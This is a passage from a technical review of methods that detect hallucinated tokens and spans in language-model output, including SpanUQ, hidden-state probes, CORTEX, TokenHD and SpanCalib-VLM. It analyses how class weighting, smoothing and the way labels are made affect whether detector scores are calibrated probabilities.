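The argument is sound for detectors that can judge only whole responses, but it is less fair to some of the systems in the comparison. FActScore, for example, checks each claim separately. Zhang and colleagues averaged its verdicts and gave every span that average, so its AUROC of 0.625 doesn't show how well the individual verdicts would have worked.

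### SpanUQ: predicting self-contradiction

SpanUQ is a small network of about 25 million parameters that reads a language model's hidden states. It finds the claims in a response and gives each one a score between 0 and 1. Its training targets measure how often the language model contradicts itself.

To make the targets, Zhang and colleagues had the language model write one main response and 20 random alternatives to each prompt. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, split the main response into single claims and judged whether each alternative supported, contradicted or did not mention each claim. The target for a claim is

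$$u^* = \frac{n_{\text{contradict}}}{n_{\text{support}} + n_{\text{contradict}}}.$$

If 12 alternatives support a claim, four contradict it and four don't mention it, $u^*$ is 4/16 = 0.25. The calculation uses no reference text. The target depends on how the alternatives were produced, since sampling more randomly would probably yield more contradictions.

The dataset has 20,000 prompts and about 293,000 labelled spans. The prompts come from encyclopedic and trivia questions, requests for explanations, biographies and collections of difficult questions. Zhang and colleagues trained a separate network for each of five language models. They counted a span as hallucinated if its target was at least 0.5, and AUROC ranged from 0.908 to 0.944. For Qwen3-14B, the average gap between score and target was 0.110.

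In tests of localisation, SpanUQ found claims with an F1 of 0.910, but this figure covers both sound and false claims, and the threshold for a correct span was an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.3. More relevantly, SpanUQ ranked highly uncertain spans above more certain ones in 94% of pairs from the same response. A single score broadcast across the response could not do this because it would give every span the same value.

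To compare SpanUQ's scores with targets, the evaluation first has to match each predicted span to a labelled one. During training, the matching procedure prefers pairs with similar boundaries and similar uncertainty. If the evaluation used the same rule, it sometimes matched spans because their scores agreed, which would make the scores look more accurate than they are.

SpanUQ is the only one of the three methods with a calibration result. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on Qwen3-14B was 0.013 without any later correction. The network predicts a mixture of three Beta distributions, which are flexible curves over the range from 0 to 1, rather than a single number, and reports the mean. The mixture accounts for much of the low error, since using it in place of a single Beta distribution cut the ECE from 0.052 to 0.020.

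Zhang and colleagues say the score approximates the probability that a span is incorrect. But the test labels come from the same procedure as the training targets, so the ECE measures how well the scores match rates of self-contradiction. Whether the scores also match error rates depends on the targets. Five people checked 2,000 spans against outside sources, one person per span.

| Target $u^*$ | Spans | Share that people judged false |
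|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,562 | 5.8% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 122 | 36.1% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 66 | 47.0% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 81 | 72.8% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 169 | 87.6% |

In every row, the share of false spans falls within the range of the targets. This is good evidence that self-contradiction was roughly calibrated as a chance of error for this model and these prompts. The bins are wide, though, and about 62% of the dataset's targets were below 0.1, so the average target in the first row was probably lower than 5.8%.

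SpanUQ's own scores are also useful for ranking spans when checked against the human labels. Removing the 20% of spans with the highest scores reduced the share of false spans among the rest from 18.6% to 10.5%, while removing the same number by token entropy reduced it only to 15.2%. Zhang and colleagues did not report an ECE against the human labels, so SpanUQ's scores remain untested as probabilities of error.

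The targets also miss errors that a model makes consistently, as token probability does. If a model repeats an error in all 20 alternatives, none of them contradicts it and $u^*$ is 0. About 90 of the 372 false spans in the human check had targets below 0.2, so even a network that predicted every target exactly would give about a quarter of these errors a low score.

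## Token classifiers trained on binary labels

A token classifier can learn to catch even errors that the language model repeats in every sample, because the classifier's training labels come from people or from checks against outside sources. Each label is binary, but the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1.

### From yes or no to a probability

Suppose that 100 dates in the training data look identical to a classifier, and that 30 of them are hallucinated. The classifier has to give all 100 the same score $s$. Most token classifiers learn by minimising cross-entropy, a loss of $-\log s$ on each hallucinated token and $-\log(1-s)$ on each sound one. If a fraction $q$ of the tokens are hallucinated, the average loss and its slope are

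$$L(s) = -q\log s - (1-q)\log(1-s), \qquad L'(s) = \frac{s-q}{s(1-s)}.$$

The slope is negative below $q$ and positive above it, so the loss is smallest at $s = q$. For the 100 dates, the average loss per date is 0.61 at a score of 0.3, 0.69 at 0.5, and 0.76 at 0.1. The classifier can learn this score even if no annotator expresses doubt. Unlike a vote share, which reflects disagreement between annotators about the same word, this score reflects different labels on similar words.

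The argument holds only if there is plenty of data, the classifier is flexible enough to give each kind of word its own score, and errors are as common in new text as in the training text. The last condition can fail even within one dataset. RAGTruth contains answers that six language models wrote from source documents, with hallucinations marked by people. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (Yamada and Arase, 2026) reports that 8.6% of characters are hallucinated in its training portion of RAGTruth's question-answering data, but 5.4% in the test portion. A classifier calibrated on the training portion would probably give scores that are too high on the test portion.

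The score also matches how often the label is positive, so its meaning depends on how the labels were made. If a fraction $q$ of annotators would mark a word and the label is the majority of three independent votes, the label is positive with probability $3q^2 - 2q^3$. If one annotator in five would mark the word, this probability is 0.10. A classifier can therefore be perfectly calibrated to majority labels and still understate the fraction of annotators who would mark a word, which is one reason to train on vote shares instead.

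Many classifiers give up calibration deliberately. Hallucinated tokens are rare, so developers often multiply the loss on them by a weight $\alpha$, usually the ratio of sound to hallucinated tokens. The best score then becomes

$$s = \frac{\alpha q}{\alpha q + 1 - q}.$$

In RAGTruth as a whole, 5.6% of words are hallucinated, so $\alpha$ is about 17. A word with a 5.6% chance of being hallucinated then gets a score of 0.5, and one with a 30% chance gets 0.88. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (Itkin, 2026) trained a small recurrent network with this weight. Only about 16% of the words it scored above 0.5 were hallucinated; with calibrated scores, more than half would have been. The weighting doesn't change the order of ideal scores, so its effect on calibration can go unnoticed in AUROC, which depends only on order.

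The loss matters as much as the labels. Yamada and Arase also train on binary labels, but their model predicts each masked part of an answer from the source text, and its confidence is the sum of two cosine similarities. The loss pushes this confidence above 1.4 for sound spans and below 0.8 for hallucinated ones, and has no effect beyond those limits. This training doesn't make the confidence match how often spans are sound.

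### Hidden-state probes in 2023

CH-Wang and colleagues trained classifiers on a language model's hidden states. Llama-2-13b generated news summaries, conversational replies and restaurant descriptions from given information. Three annotators marked the hallucinations in each text, and a token counted as hallucinated if at least two had marked it.

The simplest classifier, a linear probe, takes the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_i$ of token $i$ and outputs

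$$s_i = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^\top \mathbf{h}_i + b),$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and training sets $\mathbf{w}$ and $b$. A second kind of probe takes a weighted average of the hidden states up to that point. CH-Wang and colleagues trained two probes for every layer of the model and also combined them all. They used cross-entropy without class weights, so these probes fit the argument above better than most later ones do.

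Their evaluation, however, was about finding spans. Annotators usually agreed on what was wrong but not on where it started and stopped. In one restaurant description, one marked "high rated" and another only "high". Requiring an exact match would count that as a complete miss, so CH-Wang and colleagues gave partial credit. With $A$ as the set of annotated spans and $P$ the set of predicted spans,

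$$\text{recall} = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a \in A}\frac{|a \cap \bigcup P|}{|a|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\frac{|p \cap \bigcup A|}{|p|},$$

where $\bigcup P$ contains every token in any predicted span. If the label is "high" and the detector marks "high rated", recall is 1, precision is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67.

This measure is lenient towards fragmented marks. Suppose a detector marks all of a five-word hallucination and one span of five non-hallucinated words elsewhere. Its precision is 1/2, its recall is 1 and its F1 is 0.67. If it marks only the first, third and fifth words of the hallucination and still marks the false span, it has three correct spans and one false one. Precision rises to 3/4, recall falls to 3/5, and F1 stays at 0.67.

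| Span F1 with partial credit | News summaries | Conversation | Restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random marking, at the best rate | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.13 |
| Linear probe, best layer | 0.52 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Averaging probes, all layers | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| Expert human | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.56 |

The probes did about as well as a professional annotator who had not helped to make the labels. On conversations, random marking already scored 0.75, so the probes' result there is less impressive than it looks. The probes also transferred badly. For news summaries, a probe's F1 at identifying responses with any hallucination was 0.75 on the model's own errors, but 0.17 on errors that people had written into reference summaries. If classification gets this much worse on a different kind of text, frequencies learned on the original kind are unlikely to hold there either.

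### Flagging invented names as the model writes

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) extends probes to long answers with no source document. It focuses on false entities, such as names, dates and citations, because an entity has clear boundaries and a probe can score it as soon as the model writes it.

Claude Sonnet 4, with web search, picked out the entities in each answer and labelled them as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. The last two counted as hallucinated. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 labels. In a separate test on rephrased Wikipedia passages with planted errors, the procedure caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct entities. If the training labels had the same error rates, a probe that learned the label frequencies perfectly would give a score of about 0.16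 to a certainly correct entity and about 0.81 to a certainly fabricated one.

Obeso and colleagues trained linear probes and also LoRA probes, which add small trainable adjustments to the language model itself. The loss has two parts:

$$(1-\omega)\sum_i w_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, s_i) \;+\; \omega \sum_{e}\text{BCE}\big(y_e, \max_{i \in e} s_i\big).$$

BCE is the cross-entropy loss, $y$ is the label, and $e$ runs over the labelled entities. The weight $w_i$ is 10 for tokens inside an entity and 1 for other tokens. During training, $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1, which shifts the emphasis from single tokens to the highest-scoring token of each entity. This suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where perhaps only the last digits are wrong.

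Both features can make a token's score differ from the frequency of hallucination among similar tokens. Suppose that of ten tokens that look alike to the probe, one belongs to a hallucinated entity, one to a supported entity and eight to no entity. The frequency of hallucination is 0.1, but the tenfold weight on entity tokens raises the best score to 10/28, or about 0.36. By the end of training, only the second part of the loss remains. It ignores tokens outside entities and all but the highest-scoring token in each entity, so it doesn't train the ignored tokens' scores to match a frequency.

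The highest score in an entity, however, could be calibrated as the probability that the entity has a hallucinated label, because the second part of the loss is ordinary, unweighted cross-entropy on entities. Using the score this way requires knowing where each entity starts and ends. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) trains a nonlinear probe on similar labels and adds loss terms that encourage sparse scores and consistency within spans. These terms may also move the scores away from the observed label frequencies.

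| AUROC for entities, Llama-3.3-70B | General questions | Medical questions | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The medical questions were not in the training data, so the probes carried over to a new subject better than the 2023 probes did. They also worked on text from other models, usually with an AUROC 0.02 to 0.04 lower. But an AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many false alarms. On the general questions, the LoRA probe caught 72% of hallucinated entities at a cutoff that flagged 10% of supported ones. If one entity in ten were hallucinated, fewer than half of the entities flagged at that cutoff would be hallucinated.

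Obeso and colleagues also used the scores to withhold answers. If any token in an answer to a short factual question scored above a cutoff, the system replaced the answer with a statement that it didn't know. Reducing errors meaningfully also removed about half of the correct answers. They tried a range of cutoffs, so this experiment tests the order of the scores, not their calibration.

### CORTEX: reading the answer twice

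*CORTEX* is for answers written from retrieved documents. It passes each finished answer through an open model twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without them. If the documents support a word, their presence should change the model's internal representation of that word in a characteristic way. For token $i$, the change is

$$\Delta h_i = h_i^{\text{ref}} - h_i^{\text{no-ref}}.$$

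A supported word can still show little change of its own. If an answer first states a price from the documents and later refers back to it, the later words depend on the documents mainly through the earlier ones. CORTEX therefore calculates how much of the change could have come from earlier words, using the attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which measure how strongly the model draws on token $j$ when it processes token $i$. It subtracts that amount to get a contextual residual:

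$$c_i = \Delta h_i - \sum_{j<i}\alpha_{ij}\,\Delta h_j.$$

A small neural network takes $\Delta h_i$ and $c_i$ and outputs a score between 0 and 1. Its cross-entropy loss weights hallucinated tokens by the ratio of non-hallucinated to hallucinated tokens, so the raw scores overestimate how often tokens are hallucinated.

A final step smooths the scores so that neighbouring tokens tend to have similar scores. The table shows results on RAGTruth's question-answering data with Qwen3-8B as the open model. Average precision summarises precision at every level of recall. SAPLMA is a probe on ordinary hidden states, and RAGLens uses features that a separate network extracts from the model's internal values.

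| Average precision for tokens | Before smoothing | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| RAGLens | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| CORTEX | 0.53 | 0.59 |

Without the contextual residual and smoothing, CORTEX had an average precision of 0.47, so the residual accounts for more of its lead than the comparison of two readings does. Smoothing helped all three methods. On HalluRAG, a second dataset whose labels cover whole sentences, smoothed RAGLens slightly beat smoothed CORTEX with two of the three open models.

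SAPLMA's AUROC in the same test was 0.88, whereas Itkin's linear probes on hidden states reached only 0.54 to 0.57 on RAGTruth. The figures aren't directly comparable, because Itkin tested answers from one model at a time, while the CORTEX experiments pooled question-answering responses from several. But CORTEX and SAPLMA did well enough to cast doubt on Itkin's general conclusion that a model's internal values do not reliably encode whether it is hallucinating.

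### Smoothing and its effect on calibration

Smoothing works because hallucinated words come in runs. Itkin calculated that in RAGTruth, the probability that a word is hallucinated is 0.902 if the previous word is hallucinated and 0.006 if it isn't. The median hallucinated span is five words long and the mean is 9.4. Knowing whether a word is hallucinated removes 76% of the uncertainty about whether the next one is.

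Neighbouring tokens are especially useful late in a span. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) tests whether detectability depends on a token's position in its span. According to Itkin's summary of the results, entropy detects the first token with an AUROC near 0.8 but is close to chance on the later ones. Once a model has written an invented first name, the surname may be easy to predict.

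CORTEX smooths the raw token scores by assigning a weight to every possible labelling of an answer's tokens as hallucinated or sound. The weight is the product of one factor for each token and one for each neighbouring pair. A token's factor is its raw score $s_i$ if the labelling marks it as hallucinated and $1 - s_i$ if not. A pair's factor is 0.993 if the two labels agree and 0.007 if they differ. A token's smoothed score is the total weight of the labellings that mark it as hallucinated, divided by the total weight of all labellings. The standard forward–backward algorithm computes this score without listing every labelling.

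Suppose an answer contains only the words "painter Anna van Dijk won", and the name is hallucinated. The raw scores below are made-up outputs for a classifier with the class weight of 17. The third column removes the effect of that weight. The last column repeats the smoothing with RAGTruth's own frequencies, which are 0.902, 0.006 and a 5.6% chance that the first word is hallucinated.

| Word | Raw score | Class weight removed | Smoothed as in CORTEX | Smoothed with RAGTruth's frequencies |
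|---|---|---|---|---|
| painter | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Anna | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| van | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.24 |
| Dijk | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| won | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

Both versions raise "van" to the level of the rest of the name, as intended, but CORTEX's version also puts the two words that are not hallucinated above 0.5. The correct labelling, with only the name hallucinated, fits the raw scores about 80 times better than the labelling with all five words hallucinated. But it changes label twice, and each change multiplies its weight by 0.007, so the other labelling ends up with about 250 times as much weight.

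For the name, the last two columns differ by a factor of almost three. CORTEX's smoothing treats hallucinated and non-hallucinated tokens as equally common and equally likely to be followed by a token of the same kind. Setting that likelihood to 0.993 implies that hallucinated runs average 143 tokens, compared with about ten words in RAGTruth. If the raw scores were ideal and each word provided independent evidence, the last column would be calibrated but CORTEX's would not.

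In a longer answer, smoothing with the same setting can miss a short error. If the words on both sides are certainly sound, marking a span as hallucinated requires two label changes, so the span's words need combined odds of about 20,000 to 1. A raw score of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, so it takes at least four such words in a row. About a tenth of RAGTruth's hallucinated spans are a single word. Average precision can still rise, because it counts tokens and long spans contain most of the hallucinated ones. In the CORTEX experiments, smoothing also merged separate errors into one span that included the sound words between them.

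Even with the right frequencies, smoothing can make scores too extreme. Three neighbouring words might each score 0.8 for the same reason, such as a date that isn't in the documents. Smoothing multiplies their odds as if they were three separate pieces of evidence, which gives 64 to 1, or 0.98, before accounting for label changes. This is likely to happen often because hidden states of neighbouring tokens contain much of the same information. The CORTEX experiments measured average precision and AUROC, so they don't show how large the effect is.

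A conditional random field learns from the data both the scores for single words and how labels follow one another, so the persistence doesn't have to be set by hand. Itkin found that its AUROC was 0.67 using each word's score without its neighbours and 0.85 using the forward–backward algorithm. Itkin calls the first set of scores "severely miscalibrated", but AUROC measures only the order of scores, not their calibration. The forward–backward scores may well be better calibrated too, since training fits the probability of the whole sequence of labels, but that would have to be tested separately.

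### Two attempts to measure calibration

In *HalLoc*, Park, Kim and Kim (2025) argue for calibrated token probabilities and measure calibration. Their dataset has about 156,000 texts about images, most of which contain errors that GPT-4 inserted at known positions. They trained a small classifier to give each token four scores, one each for false objects, attributes, relationships and scenes.

Because hallucinated tokens are rare, Park and colleagues calculated ECE separately for hallucinated and sound tokens, then averaged the two. For false objects in image captions, the version that reads only the text and the image had an error of 21.6% on hallucinated tokens and 0.14% on sound ones, for an average of 10.9%. Separating the groups changes what the measure means. If ten words each have a score of 0.3 and three of them are hallucinated, the scores are perfectly calibrated. But the gap between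 score and outcome is 0.7 for the hallucinated words, whose outcome is always 1, and 0.3 for the sound words, whose outcome is always 0, so the averaged error is 0.5. The averaged error is zero only if the detector scores every hallucinated word at 1 and every sound word at 0.

Their figures still limit the ordinary ECE, which can't exceed the average of the two errors weighted by how common each kind of token is. About 1% of caption tokens belong to false objects, so the ordinary ECE on captions was at most about 0.4%, compared with about 1% for a detector that always output 0. For short answers to questions about images, where 28% of tokens belong to false objects, the limit is 12.5%. The classifier may therefore be quite well calibrated on this dataset, particularly on captions. Errors may be more or less frequent in ordinary model output, since the researchers decided how many to insert.

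Park and colleagues also blurred parts of the images to test whether the scores respond gradually to uncertainty. The average hallucination score rose from 19.7% to 20.0% with mild blurring and to 20.8% with strong blurring. They take this as evidence of a gradual response, but the average would also rise slowly if a few tokens' scores jumped from low to high and the rest stayed the same.

*Grounding Probes* (2026) reports ordinary ECE for whole responses. The ECE was 0.101 for LettuceDetect, a token classifier trained on binary labels; 0.073 for a probe on another model's hidden states; and 0.037 for a blend of the two. These figures are weak evidence of how well single-token scores are calibrated, because combining calibrated token scores doesn't necessarily give a calibrated response score. For example, if each of 100 tokens had an independent 2% chance of being hallucinated and a score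 of 0.02, the response would have an 87% chance of containing an error, but using the highest token score as the response score would give 0.02.

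## Token classifiers trained on graded labels

A majority label is 0 for a word that one annotator in three marked, the same as for a word that nobody marked. A graded label keeps the minority's vote, and the usual cross-entropy loss can use it without any special method. If the graded label $a$ is the mean of $n$ yes-or-no marks $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the loss is

$$L(s) = -a\log s - (1-a)\log(1-s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[-y_j\log s - (1-y_j)\log(1-s)\big],$$

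so training on vote shares is the same as training on every annotator's marks separately. As with binary labels, the best score for words that look alike to the classifier is the average of their labels. Any advantage over majority labels has to come from the votes that a majority label leaves out.

### TokenHD: errors in mathematical solutions

Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, built a detector called TokenHD for worked solutions to mathematical problems. A hallucination here is a wrong calculation, an invalid inference or an unsupported claim. Language models supply all the training labels, in four steps:

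1. GPT-4o-mini writes two solutions to each problem.
2. Four "critic" models read each solution several times and copy out the passages they judge wrong. The critics are o4-mini, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.
3. A program finds each copied passage in the solution and marks the tokens that overlap it. Only 64% of the copies matched the original exactly, so o4-mini repairs the others in up to three rounds, which raised the figure to 98%.
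4. The program averages each critic's marks over its readings, then takes a weighted average over the critics.

With $\bar a_{ik}$ as critic $k$'s average mark on token $i$, the graded label is

$$a_i = \sum_k w_k\,\bar a_{ik}, \qquad \sum_k w_k = 1.$$

Min and colleagues chose the weights that minimised the mean squared difference between $a_i$ and labels from GPT-5 and o3, two stronger and more expensive models, on a small set of solutions. The graded label therefore predicts how GPT-5 and o3 would mark the token, and it is a probability of error only to the extent that their marks are correct. Human raters, helped by another language model, gave the two models' marks 4.63 out of 5 for mathematics and science. This is good evidence that the marks are sensible, but it doesn't test whether an average of them can be treated as a probability.

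The learned weights were about 0.60 for o4-mini, 0.30 for GPT-4.1 and 0.09 for QwQ-32B, which leaves about 0.01 for the DeepSeek model. The table compares the resulting labels with those from GPT-5 and o3, using token-level F1 in percent on solutions that contain errors.

| Critics | Equal weights | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 60.21 | 78.16 |
| o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and QwQ-32B | 66.75 | 78.76 |
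| o4-mini and GPT-4.1 | 69.97 | 78.77 |

F1 needs binary labels, so the evaluation applies a cutoff of 0.5 to the graded ones, which explains part of the gain. Suppose each critic is consistent, marking the same tokens at every reading. With four equal weights, a token marked only by o4-mini and GPT-4.1 has a label of 0.50, which doesn't exceed the cutoff. With the learned weights, o4-mini's mark alone gives 0.60 and the other three critics together give 0.40, so the labels after the cutoff are the same as o4-mini's marks. This would explain why dropping the weaker critics hardly changes the right-hand column. A lower cutoff might have improved the equal-weight labels without any learning.

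A second experiment is less vulnerable to this problem. Min and colleagues trained detectors on each kind of label and compared them at a point where all left about 96% of the tokens in sound solutions unmarked. The detector trained on weighted labels had a higher F1 than the one trained on equal-weight labels, and also beat one trained on o4-mini's labels alone. The other critics therefore seem to add useful information, even though they could rarely change a label that was cut at 0.5. This is only weak evidence for graded labels, because o4-mini's readings may differ from one another, in which case the other critics can move a label over the cutoff.

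### What TokenHD detects

The detectors are Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, trained on about 49,000 solutions. They score every token without writing out any reasoning, whereas the critics in the table below had to reason about each solution and copy out the errors.

| F1 on solutions with errors (%) | Math-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
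| TokenHD, 0.6 billion | 63.64 | 61.41 | 64.34 | 64.99 |
| TokenHD, 8 billion | 64.55 | 63.62 | 68.88 | 68.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 49.45 | 47.03 | 48.92 | 46.02 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.05 | 50.59 | 56.18 | 52.53 |
| GPT-4.1 | 46.60 | 50.20 | 56.24 | 49.80 |
| o4-mini | 71.39 | 67.67 | 76.09 | 70.32 |

The smallest detector beats QwQ-32B, which is about fifty times larger and helped to label its training data. Larger detectors help mainly by raising fewer false alarms. In sound solutions, the 0.6-billion-parameter detector left 89 to 95% of tokens unmarked, while the 8-billion-parameter detector left 96 to 99% unmarked. Differences of a few points in F1 deserve little weight, because a separate check of the cutoffs gives the largest detector an F1 of 60.73 on Math-500 instead of 64.55, with no explanation.

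The detector transfers unevenly to other models and subjects. The largest version's F1 was 41.42 on Math-500 solutions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash instead of GPT-4o-mini. On GPT-4o-mini's answers to two sets of programming problems, F1 was 49.37 and 41.30, and adding programming examples to the training data raised these to 73.61 and 70.16. Scores from a detector trained on one model's algebra solutions are unlikely to be reliable probabilities for other text.

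None of these results tests the scores as graded numbers, because the test labels are binary and, unlike the training labels, don't preserve uncertainty. They are the average of GPT-5's and o3's marks, cut at 0.5, so a token that only one of the two models marks counts as sound.

The experiments also don't show whether graded training labels helped. Min and colleagues varied the critics' weights, the loss, the amount of data and the cutoffs, but they didn't train the same detector on labels converted to 0 and 1. Their appendices compare graded and binary *outputs*. On Math-500, TokenHD's AUROC was 0.89, against 0.85 for o4-mini, which had the better F1. They attribute the higher AUROC to TokenHD's graded scores, since a critic could only score each token 0 or 1. A fairer comparison would have scored the critics by the average of several readings, as in the training labels. The result also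 doesn't show which labels to train on, because a classifier trained on binary labels gives graded scores too.

Min and colleagues generated ten new solutions to each problem that GPT-4o-mini had answered wrongly, and used TokenHD to choose one. The best rule was to take the solution whose *lowest* token score was smallest, which gave a correct answer 35.2% of the time, compared with 25.8% for a majority vote. Using the mean of the highest tenth of scores did almost as well, at 34.3%. The first rule's success suggests that TokenHD gives even harmless tokens higher scores when the solution as a whole looks wrong. If the scores were calibrated for single tokens, the lowest one should be near 0 in almost every solution and give little guidance, because nearly all of them contain some token that can't be wrong, such as a word copied from the question.

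### How reweighting inflates the scores

Like many classifiers trained on binary labels, TokenHD gives the rare wrong tokens extra weight in training. Let $u$ be the fraction of a solution's tokens whose graded label is at or below a threshold, and $v = 1 - u$ the fraction above it. The loss on a token with label $a$ is

$$L(s) = -u\,a\log s - v\,(1-a)\log(1-s).$$

The best score follows as it did for class weights on binary labels, with $u/v$ as the weight:

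$$s = \frac{ua}{ua + v(1-a)}.$$

If 5% of the tokens are above the threshold, $u = 0.95$ and $v = 0.05$. The best score for a token with a true value of 0.1 is then 0.095/(0.095 + 0.045), or about 0.68.

| True value $a$ | Best score $s$ |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.30 | 0.89 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 |

The scores preserve the graded label only in this stretched form. A reader would think a token scored 0.68 is probably an error, although nine-tenths of the weighted votes are against that. A cutoff of 0.5 on the scores would select every token with a true value above 0.05, but the test labels count only tokens with a true value above 0.5. An ideal detector would need a cutoff of 0.95 to match the test labels.

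TokenHD nevertheless works well with a cutoff of 0.5. Moving either the detector's cutoff or the test labels' cutoff by 0.05 changed F1 by at most 1.7 points on four of five test sets. So few of the detector's scores can be close to 0.5, and they are probably closer to 0 or 1 than its labels are.

When $u$ and $v$ are fixed and known, undoing the distortion is easy. The weighting multiplies the odds $a/(1-a)$ by $u/v$, which is 19 here, so the correction divides the score's odds by the same number:

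$$a = \frac{vs}{vs + u(1-s)}.$$

For a score of 0.68 this gives 0.1 again. In *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022) tested the same correction on 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained classifiers to detect pneumonia with a weight of 0.5, 0.9 or 0.99 on the positive cases. Heavier weights raised the raw scores further above the observed rates of pneumonia, by almost exactly the amount the formula predicts. The corrected scores were close to the observed rates.

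The correction works only if replacing every instance of a given score with a different value would never reduce the classifier's weighted loss. Caplin and colleagues averaged several trained models to reduce random error, which makes this condition easier to meet. Dividing the odds by 19 does not remove overconfidence that has another cause, such as the classifier memorising its training data.

A further problem is that TokenHD calculates $u$ and $v$ separately for each solution. Suppose two tokens in different solutions each have a true value of 0.1. If 2% of the tokens in the first solution are above the threshold, the first token's best score is 0.84. If 20% are above it in the second solution, the second token's best score is 0.31. Correcting both scores with the average weights would give 0.40 and 0.05 instead of 0.1. The detector isn't given the weights for new text, but it can learn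 to recognise solutions with many errors, and its scores will then reflect the weights such solutions had in training.

Weights that vary between solutions can change the order of the scores. In the solution with many errors, a token with a true value of 0.3 has a best score of 0.63, while a token with a lower true value in the other solution has a best score of 0.84. A fixed weight never changes the order. Varying weights preserve the order within a single solution, but an editor who collects the highest scores from many solutions would check some of the wrong tokens first.

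The formula also fails for correct solutions. If every label in a solution is 0, then $v = 0$ and the loss is 0 whatever scores the detector gives, so it learns nothing from that solution. If the critics had a slight doubt about one token, only the first term of the loss remains, and a score of 1 for that token minimizes it. Min and colleagues added a small set of correct solutions to balance the training data, but with the loss as they define it, those solutions could not teach the detector to give correct text low scores. Calculating the weights over a large batch of solutions would avoid both problems.

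The simplest remedy is to train without weights and then lower the cutoff. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, found that this can also produce better probabilities. They compared image classifiers trained with a weight of 99 to 1 on one class with classifiers trained without weights and adjusted afterwards by the formula for $s$ above. Even on the weighted loss, the adjusted classifiers did better on average in all seven settings. For pneumonia, the loss was 0.749 instead of 0.805. Their explanation is that heavy weights reduce the benefit of careful learning. At 99 to 1, cases with a 0.3 and a 0.5 chance of pneumonia should score 0.98 and 0.99, so learning to tell them apart reduces the loss only slightly.

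Min and colleagues found the opposite for yes-or-no decisions. At about the same false-alarm level, reweighted training gave a higher F1 than plain training on all four mathematical test sets. Matching the false alarms accounts for a change of cutoff, so the weighting seems to have improved how the scores rank tokens. The two findings are compatible because Autor and colleagues mainly measured the quality of probabilities and found a smaller effect on yes-or-no decisions, with none in two settings. Weighting may help a detector find errors while making its scores worse as probabilities. No experiment measured TokenHD's calibration, so it is not known whether weighting made its probabilities worse.

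### SpanCalib-VLM: one output for marks and one for vote shares

When people have voted on whether each word is hallucinated, a detector can learn to predict the vote share directly. *SpanCalib-VLM* (Abebe and Moslem, 2026) takes this approach in an entry to SHROOM-Visions, the 2026 competition on texts about images. The system combines a token classifier, called the tagger, with a model that generates a list of hallucinated spans.

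The tagger reads the question and the response with XLM-RoBERTa-Large, a multilingual text model. An image model, SigLIP, divides the picture into 196 patches and represents each as a vector. Cross-attention then adds a weighted mixture of these vectors to the representation of each token. From the result, three small networks calculate a score $\hat y$ for the binary label, a score $\hat p$ for the vote share, and probabilities $\hat{\mathbf c}$ for five types of error. The loss is

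$$\mathcal{L} = \text{BCE}(\hat y, y) + (\hat p - p)^2 + 0.5\,\text{CE}(\hat{\mathbf c}, \mathbf c),$$

averaged over tokens, where BCE and CE are cross-entropy losses. Squared error, like cross-entropy, is smallest at the mean of the targets, so $\hat p$ should approach the average vote share of similar tokens.

The two scores can differ widely on the same word. If each annotator has a 0.2 chance of marking it, the best $\hat p$ is 0.2. The best $\hat y$ depends on how many votes make a binary label positive, which Abebe and Moslem don't specify. With three annotators, it is 0.49 if one vote is enough and 0.10 if a majority is needed.

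The second component is Qwen3.5-4B, a language model that also reads images. Abebe and Moslem fine-tuned it to list the hallucinated spans. With $P_c$ as the tagger's score for character $c$, and $M_c$ as 1 if Qwen marks the character and 0 otherwise, the final score is

$$s_c = 0.55\,P_c + 0.45\,M_c.$$

This rule would make even a perfect prediction of the vote share inaccurate. If the tagger correctly gives 0.33 to a word that one in three annotators marked, the final score is 0.63 when Qwen marks the word and 0.18 when it doesn't.

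The rule also makes Qwen's marks decisive at most cutoffs, because any character that Qwen marks scores at least 0.45. IoU on the English validation data was 0.391 at cutoffs of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. At 0.50, a character that Qwen marks also needs a tagger score above 0.09, and IoU on the texts with hallucinations fell from 0.196 to 0.065. Much of the hallucinated text that Qwen had found must therefore have had a tagger score below 0.09, although every hallucinated character has a vote share of at least 0.33.

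| English | Correlation | IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Tagger alone, validation | 0.369 | 0.326 |
| Qwen alone, validation | 0.285 | 0.375 |
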